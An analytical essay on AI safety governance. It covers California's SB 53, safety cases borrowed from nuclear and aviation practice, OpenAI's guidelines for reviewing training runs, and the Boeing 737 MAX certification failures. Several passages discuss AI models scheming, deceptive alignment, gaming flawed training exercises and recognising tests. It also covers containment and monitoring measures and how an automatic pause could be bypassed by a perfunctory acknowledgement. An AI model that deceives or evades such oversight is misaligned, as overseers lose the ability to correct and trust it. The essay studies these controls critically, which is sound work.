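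SB 53 does little to stop a developer that is about to break its safety plan from rewriting the plan first. A developer that makes a material change has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's consent.

Punishing companies for breaking their own plans may also encourage them to write vague ones. Suppose one developer promises to withhold any model that answers more than one in 10,000 requests for help with a weapon, and another promises only "appropriate safeguards". If each then releases a model that answers one in 1,000, the first has broken its plan and could owe $1 million, but the second probably hasn't, although its model is equally dangerous. The ban on misleading statements would help only if the second developer also misdescribed the risk.

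Companies sometimes hold back when no law requires it. Anthropic's pause in releasing new models is one example, and Lehane writes that OpenAI has slowed or stopped development before. These cases show that voluntary limits can restrain a company, but not that they would do so when a competitor was about to take its customers, or that they would restrain a less cautious developer.

The leading developers no longer defend complete self-regulation. Lehane admits that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules", and wants independent checks and standards that are accountable to democratic institutions. The companies still disagree about how much power outsiders should have, with proposals ranging from a government evaluator that can only advise to one that can block a release.

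A law that gives the government the final say could still leave developers to make the real decisions. Under OpenAI's blueprint, the testing center would develop its methods with the companies and rely partly on measurements they supply. Khan argues that whoever defines the benchmark for self-improving AI also defines what counts as dangerous. Aviation has the same weakness, since industry bodies write most of its technical methods. But many manufacturers, suppliers and airlines take part, and American and European authorities review the results. There are only about five frontier AI developers, so one company's preferences could have much more influence. Khan also sees an advantage in the small number, because the government could assess every leading model itself instead of relying on auditors the developers pay.

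### Evidence to collect in 2027

Researchers could test whether the safety plans companies write for themselves restrain them by studying how the companies revise those plans. SB 53 requires large developers to publish every material change and explain the reason for it. If companies mostly loosened a limit just after a model had approached or exceeded it, the plans would be doing little to restrain them. If they tightened limits about as often as they loosened them, or changed limits before they knew the test results, the developers' claim that plans need to adapt would be more convincing.

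In a second test, a developer and a government evaluator could assess the same models separately and record their conclusions before seeing each other's. If the evaluator rarely found a serious problem that the developer had missed, a power to block releases would mostly add delay. If it often found such problems, the developers' greater knowledge would be a poor reason to let them decide alone. The evaluator would need full access to the models, or a lack of findings would prove very little.

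The auditors hired under the accord could provide evidence too, if they publish their conclusions. One case in which a company delayed a profitable release after an auditor objected would be more informative than a dozen favorable reports. New York's new office could test the complaint about slow rules. If the office took a year to write a requirement for risk assessments, and the requirement still made sense for the models on sale by then, the complaint would be much weaker.

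Confidentiality will make some outside checks harder. California exempts incident reports and assessments of internal use from its public records law, and its annual summaries, due from January 2027, will be anonymous. The exemption protects trade secrets and keeps security flaws from attackers. It also means outsiders may learn of a serious incident but not which developer was involved, so they can't check whether that developer had followed its plan.

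## Whether an AI safety case proves what a nuclear or aviation one does

To check a company's judgment of its own product's safety, an outsider needs the company's reasoning as well as the test results. In nuclear power and several other industries, companies set out that reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. AI companies have adopted the term, so someone who knows that nuclear plants need safety cases may assume that an AI model with one has passed a similar test. Whether it has depends on what the safety case contains and who had the power to reject it.

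### How a safety case works

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objectives are the level of safety the system has to reach, and the scope is the conditions under which the argument holds. The arguments explain why the evidence is relevant and sufficient. Test reports or a list of good practices the developer followed are therefore not a safety case on their own. A reviewer should assume the system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise.

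In an example with invented figures, a manufacturer claims that its infusion pump will seriously injure no more than ten patients per 100 million infusions when used on adult wards where staff follow the manual. Its engineers identify three hazards: the pump can deliver too much of a drug, let air into a vein, or stop without sounding an alarm. They divide the limit among the three, allowing at most four serious injuries per 100 million infusions from overdoses and at most three from each of the other hazards.

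The engineers then argue that the pump meets the limit for overdoses. Its controller delivers too much about once in 100,000 infusions, and a separate shut-off valve fails to stop one such error in 1,000. If the two fail independently, a patient gets an overdose about once in 100 million infusions. The evidence consists of test records for the controller, laboratory trials of the valve, and a wiring diagram showing that they share no parts, which is needed to justify multiplying the two figures.

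Next, a reviewer who did not work on the pump looks for gaps. She notices that a nurse might type in the wrong body weight, and the controller and the valve would then both accept the same wrong dose. The engineers had missed this hazard, so they enter it in the hazard log, a running record of hazards, the measures against them and the work still to do. They also add a check on the weight. Two years later, the hospital switches to a more concentrated version of the drug. The pump hasn't changed, but the manufacturer has to reopen the safety case because the original argument assumed the weaker version.

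Engineers often draw these arguments as diagrams. In Goal Structuring Notation, a widely used format, the main claim sits at the top, narrower claims branch off below it, and the lowest boxes refer to test results or other data. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* emphasizes that engineers should start the safety case when they start the design and maintain it until the system goes out of use. If the pump's engineers had started theirs a week before the launch, they would have found the wrong-weight hazard too late to change the design cheaply.

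### From nuclear plants to the Nimrod

Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965. A company needs a license to run a nuclear site there and must justify the plant's safety in writing at each stage from design to decommissioning. The regulator can refuse permission if the justification is inadequate.

Other industries adopted safety cases after a series of accidents. Buhl and colleagues write that energy, petrochemical and transport companies had traditionally shown that a system was safe by following detailed design rules. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s made people doubt that the rules led companies to examine the safety of the whole system. In 1988, explosions and fire on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, recommended that operators submit a safety case for each offshore installation,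 and Britain made this a legal requirement in 1992.

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that it had been a paper exercise. The people responsible for it already believed the Nimrod was safe because the type had flown for decades, and they were documenting that belief.

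The Nimrod safety case shows that a document can have all the parts of a safety case even if nobody has searched seriously for hazards. AI developers could easily make the same mistake. A company that has released ten models without a catastrophe may feel sure that the eleventh is safe, and its staff may write the safety case to support that belief. They would have less excuse than the Nimrod's engineers, because the eleventh model is a new system with abilities the first ten lacked.

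It is also unclear how well safety cases work in general. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence, though most practitioners consider safety cases effective. Serious accidents are rare, so comparing accident rates with and without safety cases would take a long time, and other changes in the industry would make the result hard to interpret. Critics, including Nancy Leveson, have argued that safety cases can create false assurance because a good one is very hard to write and review.

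### Aviation as a precedent

AI papers often cite aviation alongside nuclear power as an industry that uses safety cases. That is true of some military aviation. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* cites evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation, and mentions published NASA studies that use the same notation. Neither example concerns airliners, whose safety record most readers will have in mind.

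Civil aircraft certification relies mainly on rules. The FAA's airworthiness standards do not require one overall argument that the airplane is safe. The closest equivalent is the system safety assessment, which resembles a safety case because it concerns outcomes and needs an argument to connect the evidence to the limit.

By Buhl and colleagues' definition, the approval of an airliner's software is not a safety case. They say that a safety case must ultimately show that the system is safe enough, and that showing the developer used the best testing techniques doesn't qualify. Aviation approves software largely by checking that the developer followed a demanding process.

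AI developers therefore cannot cite airliners' low accident rate as evidence that safety cases work. The comparison could even count against them, because an AI company writing a safety case under its own framework sets its own safety limit, which an airliner's manufacturer cannot do.

### The AI proposals of 2024

In early 2024, Joshua Clymer and three co-authors proposed safety cases for advanced AI. They described safety cases as a method that six British industries used, and applied it to catastrophes that would cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. They focused on decisions to deploy a model for a limited period, but thought developers could adapt the method to training decisions.

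Later that year, Buhl and colleagues sketched what a safety case for a model of the time might contain, but they did not claim that it would be good enough to use.

| Part | What the sketch contains |
|---|---|
| Scope | A model with a trillion parameters, open to anyone with a free account, with an AI assistant that flags suspected misuse to staff |
| Objective | A chance below one in 10 million a year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people |
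| Argument | The model lacks the abilities it would need to cause such harm, even if it tried |
| Evidence | Reports on risk identification, expert consultation, capability tests and outside red-teaming, and a forecast of how much later improvements could add |

The sketch allows a margin for a year of expected gains from better prompting and tools, and for some further training. Once these gains use up the margin, the safety case expires and the developer needs a new one. This upkeep addresses the problem that customers keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release.

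The sketch also gives a number, unlike the leading companies' safety frameworks. This ambitious figure is one two-thousandth of the HSE's limit for an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people, though it concerns a much larger disaster. Testing alone could not establish it, so the developer has to argue that a model without certain abilities could hardly cause the disaster.

This "inability argument" is the simplest kind of AI safety case, but the leading developers are losing the ability to make it. Anthropic's models, for example, now pass most of its quick tests of biological knowledge. For more dangerous models, Buhl and colleagues suggest arguing either that the safeguards work or that the model will not use its abilities to cause a catastrophe. Both are harder to support. Developers can test whether a model is able to design a pathogen, but an argument about safeguards has to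 cover attackers who haven't tried yet, and an argument about what a model will choose to do has to cover untested situations. Buhl and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of such systems.

The most useful requirement of a safety case is that the developer must justify its safety framework as well as show that it followed the framework. For example, it has to explain why a model below every capability threshold is safe enough to release. California's SB 53 requires developers to follow their frameworks but has no test of whether they are strict enough. If a regulator demanded a safety case and could reject it, a company could no longer comply just by following a weak framework.

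### What the York researchers found missing

Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan of the University of York criticize this line of research in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. They point out that AI researchers justify safety cases by citing their use in safety-critical industries. That justification holds only if the AI versions keep the techniques those industries use. If they don't, the nuclear industry's experience is no reason to trust them, and developers should find another name for the evidence they present at launch. The three researchers make a narrower accusation than "safety revisionism", because they think the AI researchers are rigorous and mean to borrow the method properly.

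Their main objection is that most AI safety cases concern the moment of deployment. An aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development. Tests, such as firing birds into it, are only one step. In many AI safety cases, the developer instead argues that a model is safe to release because testers couldn't find anything wrong with it. Yet some of the best opportunities to reduce risk come earlier. A developer can filter material about weapons out of the training data, or decide not to build a model whose reasoning people couldn't read. A developer that starts its safety case after training has already made both decisions.

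The objection is fair to most of the papers, but less fair to Buhl and colleagues, who say that safety cases can also inform the decision to start a training run, and that developers in some industries begin a safety case before the system exists. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that several of the papers mention the rest of a system's life, but complain that the mentions are too brief.

Another fault is giving evidence without arguing that it supports the claim. In one published template for arguing that a model can't help with cyberattacks, the claim that the model "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" rests directly on evidence. If that evidence is that the model failed 50 hacking exercises, someone still has to argue that real attacks are at least as hard as the exercises, and that the testers got as much out of the model as a skilled criminal would. A reader who disagrees needs to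 be able to see which of these steps is wrong.

The York researchers also find the hazard analysis thin. The pump's engineers began by asking how the pump could hurt someone, but AI researchers usually begin with the catastrophes they fear most. This leaves it unclear whether giving a model the wrong objective is a hazard from the start, or only once the damage could reach billions of dollars. A model that flatters its users might harm some of them psychologically, but some AI safety cases would leave this out because it is not a catastrophe. Feakins, Habli and Morgan ask who decides what counts as a hazard.

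The York researchers disagree with researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute on two further points. The institute's researchers proposed dividing the work into parts, such as a separate "pretraining safety case". The York researchers think this could hide problems that arise when decisions at one stage affect another. The institute's researchers also implied that arguments about a developer's organization and culture are relevant only for models with limited abilities. The York researchers think such arguments matter more as models become more capable and harder to understand. The Nimrod failure supports their view, since it was largely a failure of attitude.

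They make a weaker criticism when they object to the idea, from Clymer's paper, that regulators could turn successful safety arguments into fixed standards. They argue that a safety case is supposed to be flexible, but that flexibility also lets a company adapt its argument to the result it wants. Later in their own paper, they also call for industry standards for AI hazards themselves, modeled on the car industry's safety integrity levels.

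They also discuss existential catastrophe, whose severity seems infinite, so that even a negligible chance of it would seem to outweigh everything else. They suggest that the British ALARP principle eases this problem because it lets a company deploy a system once further precautions would cost grossly more than they were worth. But if the harm counted as infinite, no precaution could cost too much, and the company could never stop adding them. ALARP helps only after someone has chosen a finite weight for the catastrophe, which is the difficult part.

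### The York researchers' own case

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* includes a worked example in Goal Structuring Notation. The example's main claim is that a frontier AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact". The argument for it covers two hazardous events, chosen from many. One is that the model has dangerous abilities involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The other is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing different ones.

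For each event, the researchers argue that the developer has controlled it during development, at deployment and after deployment. Each of these narrower claims has its own evidence. Marks on the diagram show where someone should add an argument about how much confidence a claim deserves, and where the case needs more work. A reader can follow a branch from the main claim down to the evidence and see what is missing.

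They also show how a developer might reason about the weapons hazard. A model learns about weapons from its training data, which are too vast for the developer to remove every relevant passage. The developer therefore trains the model to refuse, using people's ratings of its answers. Some harmful answers would still get through, so the developer also trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. The person responsible for the risk then decides whether to accept the remaining risks, including that training on ratings can make the model more likely to flatter its users. A system card might mention all of this without showing who accepted which risk or why.

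The example is better organized than a list of test results, but it is an illustration and could not justify releasing a model. Its evidence comes from published research on various methods, while a real case would need results for one system. Its main claim, that the system "does not lead to catastrophic impact", also sets no level of acceptable risk. No nuclear engineer would promise that much if the phrase were taken literally, and a looser reading is too vague to check.

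The York researchers also mention that OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reduced the rate of scheming in tests from over 10 percent to under 1 percent. A model is scheming when it secretly pursues aims of its own. The York researchers describe this result as an implicit argument about risk reduction, and suggest that a developer might accept the remaining scheming as residual risk. But to calculate that risk from the test rate, the developer would have to estimate how often similar situations come up in real use and how much damage a scheming model could do in them, and judge whether the model behaved better because it recognized the test.

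### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

In September 2026 OpenAI partly addressed the complaint about deployment. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behavior. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making safety cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed.

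OpenAI has adopted the term "safety case" but, to its credit, says its documents don't yet provide what the term implies in other fields. This answers part of the question about borrowed authority. Anyone who cites an OpenAI safety case as though it were a nuclear one is claiming more than OpenAI does.

According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the documentation has to cover three kinds of protection:

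- **Alignment during training.** Staff and automated tools review the training data, and AI agents find and repair flawed exercises in which a model could earn a high score by cheating. The company also tracks whether a model notices that it is being tested and changes its behavior.
- **Containment.** OpenAI secures both the closed environment in which the model runs and the research computers that host it, and testers keep trying to break out. The company keeps tamper-proof records of what its agents do.
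- **Monitoring.** The monitoring system should catch nearly all known kinds of misaligned behavior. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the training run pauses automatically.

A member of another team then writes a dissenting report, looking for flaws in the safety case and estimating the risk separately. The training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. A senior leader is accountable for the safety case, and the company takes this into account in performance reviews. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI is supposed to start a plan to pause every affected run.

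The dissenting report is the best of these ideas, because it gives one person the job of doubting that the model is safe. Clymer and his co-authors similarly suggest that reviewers read a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence had considered and rejected risk cases, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases. Neither objection shows that a written opposing argument wouldn't help, and after the Nimrod crash it seems reasonable to require one.

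The automatic pause may be weaker than it sounds. As 卜 describes it, the run stops if nobody acknowledges the alert in time, so a tired employee could click a button and let the run continue without dealing with the problem. The pause protects against an alert that nobody sees, but protecting against a misjudged one would require a rule about what has to happen before training may go on.

The three vetoes could also provide less protection than one might expect, because their benefit, like that of backup systems in an airplane, depends on how independent they are. If the reviewers worked independently and each had an even chance of spotting a serious flaw, all three would miss it only one time in eight. But they read the same safety case and dissenting report, and they work for the same company. A flaw that both documents omit will probably get past all of them.

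### Who reviews the case

According to Buhl and colleagues, a developer typically writes a safety case, an independent third party reviews it, and a decision-maker such as a regulator or the company's board then uses it. OpenAI's process also has a writer, a critic and a decision-maker, but all three are inside OpenAI. Its internal oversight bodies, such as the Safety and Security Committee, must be able to read the safety cases, and auditors must get enough access to check them. The company would also publish the findings of investigations into serious misalignment. These checks are useful, but none lets an outsider stop a training run.

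Internal critics have to feel free to criticize. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's oversight bodies, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni write that OpenAI fired them abruptly and that the firings have made former colleagues afraid to speak. Wang had co-led OpenAI's safety cases program, and Korbak and Balesni had each led an earlier paper sketching an AI safety case. The three say they acted within the company's working norms at the time, and that employees can no longer tell what is allowed.

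This account comes from people in a dispute with their former employer, and it doesn't establish why OpenAI dismissed them. It still points to a weakness in the guidelines. A dissenting report is of little use if its writer expects to suffer for it, and a reader outside the company can't tell whether a mild report means the training run was low-risk or the writer was cautious. Nuclear regulators' inspectors don't depend on the plant's owner for their jobs.

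OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes the company's protections for each stage of a model's life: containment during research, alignment testing and close monitoring while staff use the model, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release. This division fits the York researchers' demand for attention to the whole life of a system. It would fully meet that demand if findings from one stage could overturn a conclusion from an earlier one, as the stronger drug did for the infusion pump.

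### Confidence in the argument

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who have long worked on the assurance of critical systems, support using safety cases for AI. But they question how much confidence a safety case deserves when most of its evidence comes from testing a learned system from the outside.

Doubt about an argument can matter more than the risk calculated inside it. Take the limit in Buhl's sketch, a one-in-10-million chance a year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Imagine that a developer is 99 percent sure its argument is sound, in which case the chance is exactly at the limit. If the argument is wrong, the chance is one in 1,000. The overall chance is then:

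(0.99 × 1 in 10,000,000) + (0.01 × 1 in 1,000) ≈ 1 in 100,000

The overall chance is about 100 times the limit, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Even if the developer were 99.99 percent sure the argument was right, the overall chance would still be about twice the limit. A more precise calculation inside the argument would barely change the result. To lower the overall chance, the developer would have to find out whether the argument is wrong, or add protections that would work even if it were.

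A nuclear safety case has the same problem, and its engineers can also be overconfident, but they can draw on failure records for the parts and a physical theory of how the reactor behaves. AI developers have much less to rely on when they argue that a model will behave in a new situation as it did in a test. The same diagram can therefore justify much less confidence for an AI model than for a reactor. Bloomfield and Rushby complain that AI assurance lacks theories that would support the confidence a critical system needs.

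### Whether writing a safety case improves judgment

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, doubts that developers should write safety cases at all. In a 2025 essay he argued that they have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they harm the judgment of the people involved, and that companies should publish risk reports instead. An employee who has to argue that a model is safe may look for evidence that it is and start to believe the argument, while one who has to estimate the risk can report that it is high and still have done the job.

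Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt is describing a badly made safety case. They say that making one properly means collecting evidence about risks throughout development, which is what he wants. They compare his complaint to the old criticism of "paper safety", an exercise that only confirms what its writers already think. Buhl and colleagues add that requiring a company to write down its argument exposes its assumptions, so other people can find the mistakes.

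The reply shows that safety cases need not distort judgment, but not that AI companies will avoid the distortion. The Nimrod's safety case went wrong even though Britain's nuclear industry had used the method for decades. A company that wants to release a model before its competitors has at least as strong a motive to reach a favorable conclusion. A risk report does not remove that motive either, and Anthropic's reports rely on undefined terms such as "very unlikely". To make a sound argument with explicit steps, the company would at least have to connect those terms to the evidence.

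An experiment could test Greenblatt's claim. Researchers would collect the evidence about one model and plant ten errors in it, such as a test run on the wrong version or a hazard nobody had considered. Half of a group of experienced reviewers would read the evidence as a safety case, and half as a neutral risk report of the same length. If the safety case readers found fewer of the errors or gave lower estimates of the risk, that would be good evidence that arguing for safety misleads people. If they found more errors, the explicit structure would be working as its supporters say. A third group could read the safety case with a dissenting report, which would test OpenAI's version of the method.

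The York researchers' complaint would be just as easy to test. One team would write a safety case for a new model from the start of its development, and another would write one from the finished model alone. An outside panel would then compare the hazards each team found. If the first team found serious hazards that the second missed, or changed the training because of them, developers would have a reason to accept the extra work. If both teams found nearly the same hazards, the focus on deployment would do less harm than the critics think.

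OpenAI could publish how many of its training runs were vetoed by a leader, paused automatically, or changed by the team after a dissenting report. A long series of approvals could mean that every run was safe or that nobody wanted to object. To tell the difference, the company could occasionally send its reviewers a safety case with a serious planted flaw and publish how often they catch such flaws.

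## Who answered for aircraft and car accidents

When safety cases and audits fail to prevent an accident, someone has to answer for the harm. A company might avoid doing so because "safe" has several meanings. It could promise customers that its product is safe and then, after people have died, tell a court that it promised only to meet the regulations. If this works, loose definitions weaken accountability. Aircraft and car accidents are a good test of this idea because investigators and courts have examined some of them closely. In each case, the outcome could have depended on the meaning of "safe", on facts that someone hid, or on who had a duty to prevent the accident.

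### What the 737 MAX software did

On October 29, 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157. Both airplanes were Boeing 737 MAXs, a model the FAA had certified in March 2017.

Two reviews explain how the FAA came to certify the 737 MAX. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) is the work of specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, led by a former head of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) draws on about 600,000 pages of records. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and its tone is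 accusatory, but it quotes Boeing's internal documents at length.

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and sat in a different position, which made the airplane less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle between the wings and the oncoming air grew too steep, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down. The airplane had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. A single faulty sensor could therefore make MCAS push the nose down while the airplane was flying normally.

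This happened on both flights. MCAS pushed the Lion Air jet's nose down more than 20 times while the pilots fought it, and the Ethiopian jet's four times. It had also happened to the Lion Air jet the day before it crashed. On that flight, a third pilot riding in the cockpit told the crew to use two switches that cut electrical power to the stabilizer, and they landed safely. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but didn't mention the switches, so the next crew didn't know they had helped.

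### How Boeing rated the failure

According to the NTSB, Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS command in normal flight as "major". That rating is two severity classes below "catastrophic" and largely explains why MCAS relied on one sensor, since the FAA's ban on single failures covers only those that would be catastrophic.

The rating depended on an assumption in federal guidance that pilots would respond to this kind of failure within four seconds. In November 2012 one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The House committee found no evidence that the company told the FAA, the airlines or their pilots, and Boeing replied that no rule required it to share the documents.

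One test pilot's slow response in a simulator doesn't show how pilots in general will react. But a test pilot is probably better prepared for a malfunction than most airline pilots, so Boeing had good reason to run more tests before relying on the four-second figure.

Boeing also analyzed the wrong combination of failures. Its engineers considered the worst case, in which one sensor stops working and the other gives false readings. They had already classed this combination as potentially catastrophic, but they thought it extremely improbable and did not test it with MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review notes that they never evaluated one false reading on its own, the failure that occurred on both flights.

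A less severe failure can be more dangerous overall if it is much more common. Suppose each sensor gives false readings once in 100,000 flight hours, and the two fail independently. In a fleet that flies a million hours a year, both would fail together about once in 10,000 years, but the sensor MCAS was using would fail about ten times a year.

The analysis went out of date in March 2016, when Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and gave it more power to move the stabilizer there. Boeing had originally designed the software for steep turns at high speed. The international team found no documented safety analysis of any version after the high-speed one. Boeing had reasoned that high speed was the critical case. It had also concluded that repeated commands were no worse than a single one, because the pilots would correct the trim after each.

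In June 2016, after a test flight, an engineer asked whether repeated MCAS commands were a safety issue. A colleague answered, "I don't think this is safety", except that a pilot who fought the software could over time end up with the airplane badly out of trim. That is close to what happened in both accidents. In its later review of the MAX, the FAA (2021) listed the repeated commands as a "safety issue", along with the use of a single sensor.

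The two engineers probably meant the same thing by "safety", so their exchange is weak evidence that disputes over the word do damage. Deciding that the problem wasn't "safety" did make it easier to leave alone. But the colleague was wrong about what pilots would do, and a better definition of safety would not have corrected that.

### What the FAA and the pilots did not know

The FAA's technical staff would not have learned from Boeing's certification documents which sensors MCAS used or how far it could move the stabilizer, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review. The description of MCAS was scattered across revised documents for the previous 737. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard analysis, too late to influence the design, and important assumptions stayed in Boeing's internal papers.

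According to the minutes of a Boeing meeting in June 2013, participants warned that presenting MCAS as a new function might have "a greater certification and training impact". They therefore planned to describe it as an addition to an existing system. A Boeing employee who had authority to act for the FAA agreed.

On March 30, 2016, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual, hours after the program's leaders had approved the more powerful version of the system. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn about the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. The House committee found the timing striking but could not tell whether anyone had coordinated the two decisions.

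Boeing had a strong financial reason to keep training requirements low. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per airplane if the FAA made pilots of the previous 737 train in a simulator before flying the MAX. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so a simulator requirement could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. The FAA instead approved a computer course that it estimated would take about two hours.

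Delegation made it easier for information to stay inside the company. The FAA at first kept the right to approve the safety documents related to MCAS, then handed it to Boeing's designees. About 1,500 people worked in Boeing's delegated organization, and the FAA office that supervised it had 45. At least four designees knew about the ten-second test and did not report it. The international team believed that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. That can't be verified, but it is plausible because reliance on a single sensor is easy to notice and criticize.

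Responsibility was hard to assign even inside Boeing. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer who approved the redesign, told the committee's staff that he had not known that MCAS used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that the test pilot had taken ten seconds to respond. He said he relied on the program's engineers, whom he didn't supervise: "none of them worked for me but all of them worked for me".

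### "Compliant" in place of "safe"

After the crashes, both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the MAX's certification had complied with FAA regulations. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure didn't accept this as a defense and argued that if a compliant model could crash twice in five months, the regulatory system was broken. The international team wrote more generally that "compliance with every applicable regulation and standard does not necessarily ensure safety". Complex systems interact in ways that nobody foresaw when the rules were written.

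The FAA deemed the MAX compliant even though it did not meet all the current rules. A manufacturer that modifies an old design may keep some parts under older rules, and the FAA had first certified the 737 in 1967, so the MAX had to satisfy a mixture of requirements dating from then onward. The FAA also excused Boeing from installing a modern system that helps pilots prioritize simultaneous warnings, because Boeing argued that it would be impractical and expensive. The 737 is the only Boeing airliner without such a system, and the pilots on both flights faced a confusing set of alarms.

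The MAX may also not have complied fully with the rules that did apply. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found the documents so fragmented that it was hard to tell, and it asked the FAA to recheck several requirements. MCAS also broke Boeing's own design requirement that it not interfere with a pilot's recovery from a dive. That requirement was sound, although Bloomfield and Rushby use the MAX as an example of an airplane that met flawed requirements.

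Boeing's MAX had a defect that violated its approved design but didn't count as a safety problem. A cockpit alert was supposed to tell pilots when the two angle sensors disagreed, but it didn't work on more than 80 percent of MAX airplanes. Boeing discovered this in August 2017, planned to fix it in 2020, and told neither the FAA nor its customers until after the Lion Air crash. The FAA's acting head explained that safety regulations didn't require the alert, but that it had to work once Boeing had included it in the approved design. By contrast, MCAS, which contributed to two crashes, had passed certification.

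In December 2018, between the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the FAA estimated that without a fix to the MCAS flight-control software, the MAX could have 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, killing more than 2,900 people. The FAA let the airplane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and said it lacked the data to justify grounding it. FAA staff also judged that none of the problems they knew of by then broke the regulations.

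The FAA's decision was less reckless than the estimate makes it sound. Fifteen crashes spread evenly over 30 years would be one every two years, so a crash during a few months of repairs would have been possible but unlikely. Many people would still reject that risk for a new airliner, but passengers had no chance to because the FAA did not publish the estimate at the time. Of the five parts of a safety claim, the FAA knew the harm, the system and roughly the level of risk, and it decided alone that this level was acceptable.

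The FAA still spoke in general terms after it grounded the MAX. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019), it promised that the airplane would fly again only when the FAA "determines it is safe". By that wording, an airplane is safe when the FAA concludes that it is, which people had also believed in 2017. The list of specific safety issues in the FAA's later review was more useful because outsiders could check whether Boeing had fixed each one.

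Boeing's main defense was that it had relied on "well-accepted, industry-wide assumptions" about how pilots would react. The assumptions were standard, and the international team wanted the FAA to re-examine them for everyone. But Boeing had a test result that contradicted them, which makes its defense much weaker. The pilots were not all novices. The Lion Air captain had flown 737s for more than 5,100 hours, though the Ethiopian first officer had only 207 hours on the type.

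### Why investigators leave blame to the courts

Under Annex 13 to ICAO's founding convention, the only purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, and it must not apportion blame or liability. Accident reports are therefore, by design, a poor guide to who should be punished. US law goes further and bars the use of the NTSB's accident reports in lawsuits for damages.

This arrangement makes mechanics and pilots more likely to admit mistakes, because the investigator is not building a case against them. It also gives the investigator less reason to stop after finding a culprit. If the Indonesian investigators had stopped at the captain's incomplete log entry, they would have learned nothing about MCAS.

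The investigators' final report on Lion Air Flight 610 listed nine contributing factors. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, summarizes the report as concluding that Boeing set off the chain of events but that the accident would not have happened without the other factors. The investigators' definition of contributing factors begins with "actions, omissions, events, conditions" or combinations of them (World of Aviation, 2019). Under ICAO's version, removing such a factor would have made the accident less likely or less severe. By that test, a missing line in a maintenance log and a dangerous piece of software can both be factors, and the definition doesn't rank them or specify who had a duty to do better.

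Readers often treat the list of contributing factors as a verdict anyway. The Los Angeles Times ran a headline in which design and pilot failures were "blamed" for the crash. Boeing (2019) could praise the investigators for determining the facts and contributing factors without admitting fault, and any party could point to the factors that concerned someone else. This is a drawback of separating causes from blame, but the separation is still worthwhile as long as a court later decides who was at fault.

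### What happened to Boeing in court

The word "safe" mattered most in a case about misleading investors. In November 2018, a month after the Lion Air crash, Boeing told the public that the MAX was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found in 2022 that this was misleading. An internal review had already concluded that MCAS posed an "airplane safety issue", and Boeing had begun to redesign the software. Boeing paid $200 million and its former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, paid $1 million, without admitting or denying the findings.

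Boeing's sweeping claim about the MAX's safety helped the SEC rather than Boeing, because a known defect plainly contradicted it. The SEC might have had a harder case if Boeing had said only that the MAX met FAA regulations. The case also depended on Boeing's omission of its internal finding, because without that finding the claim would have been an ordinary boast. The order protected shareholders, whose losses were financial, and did not decide whether Boeing had wronged the passengers.

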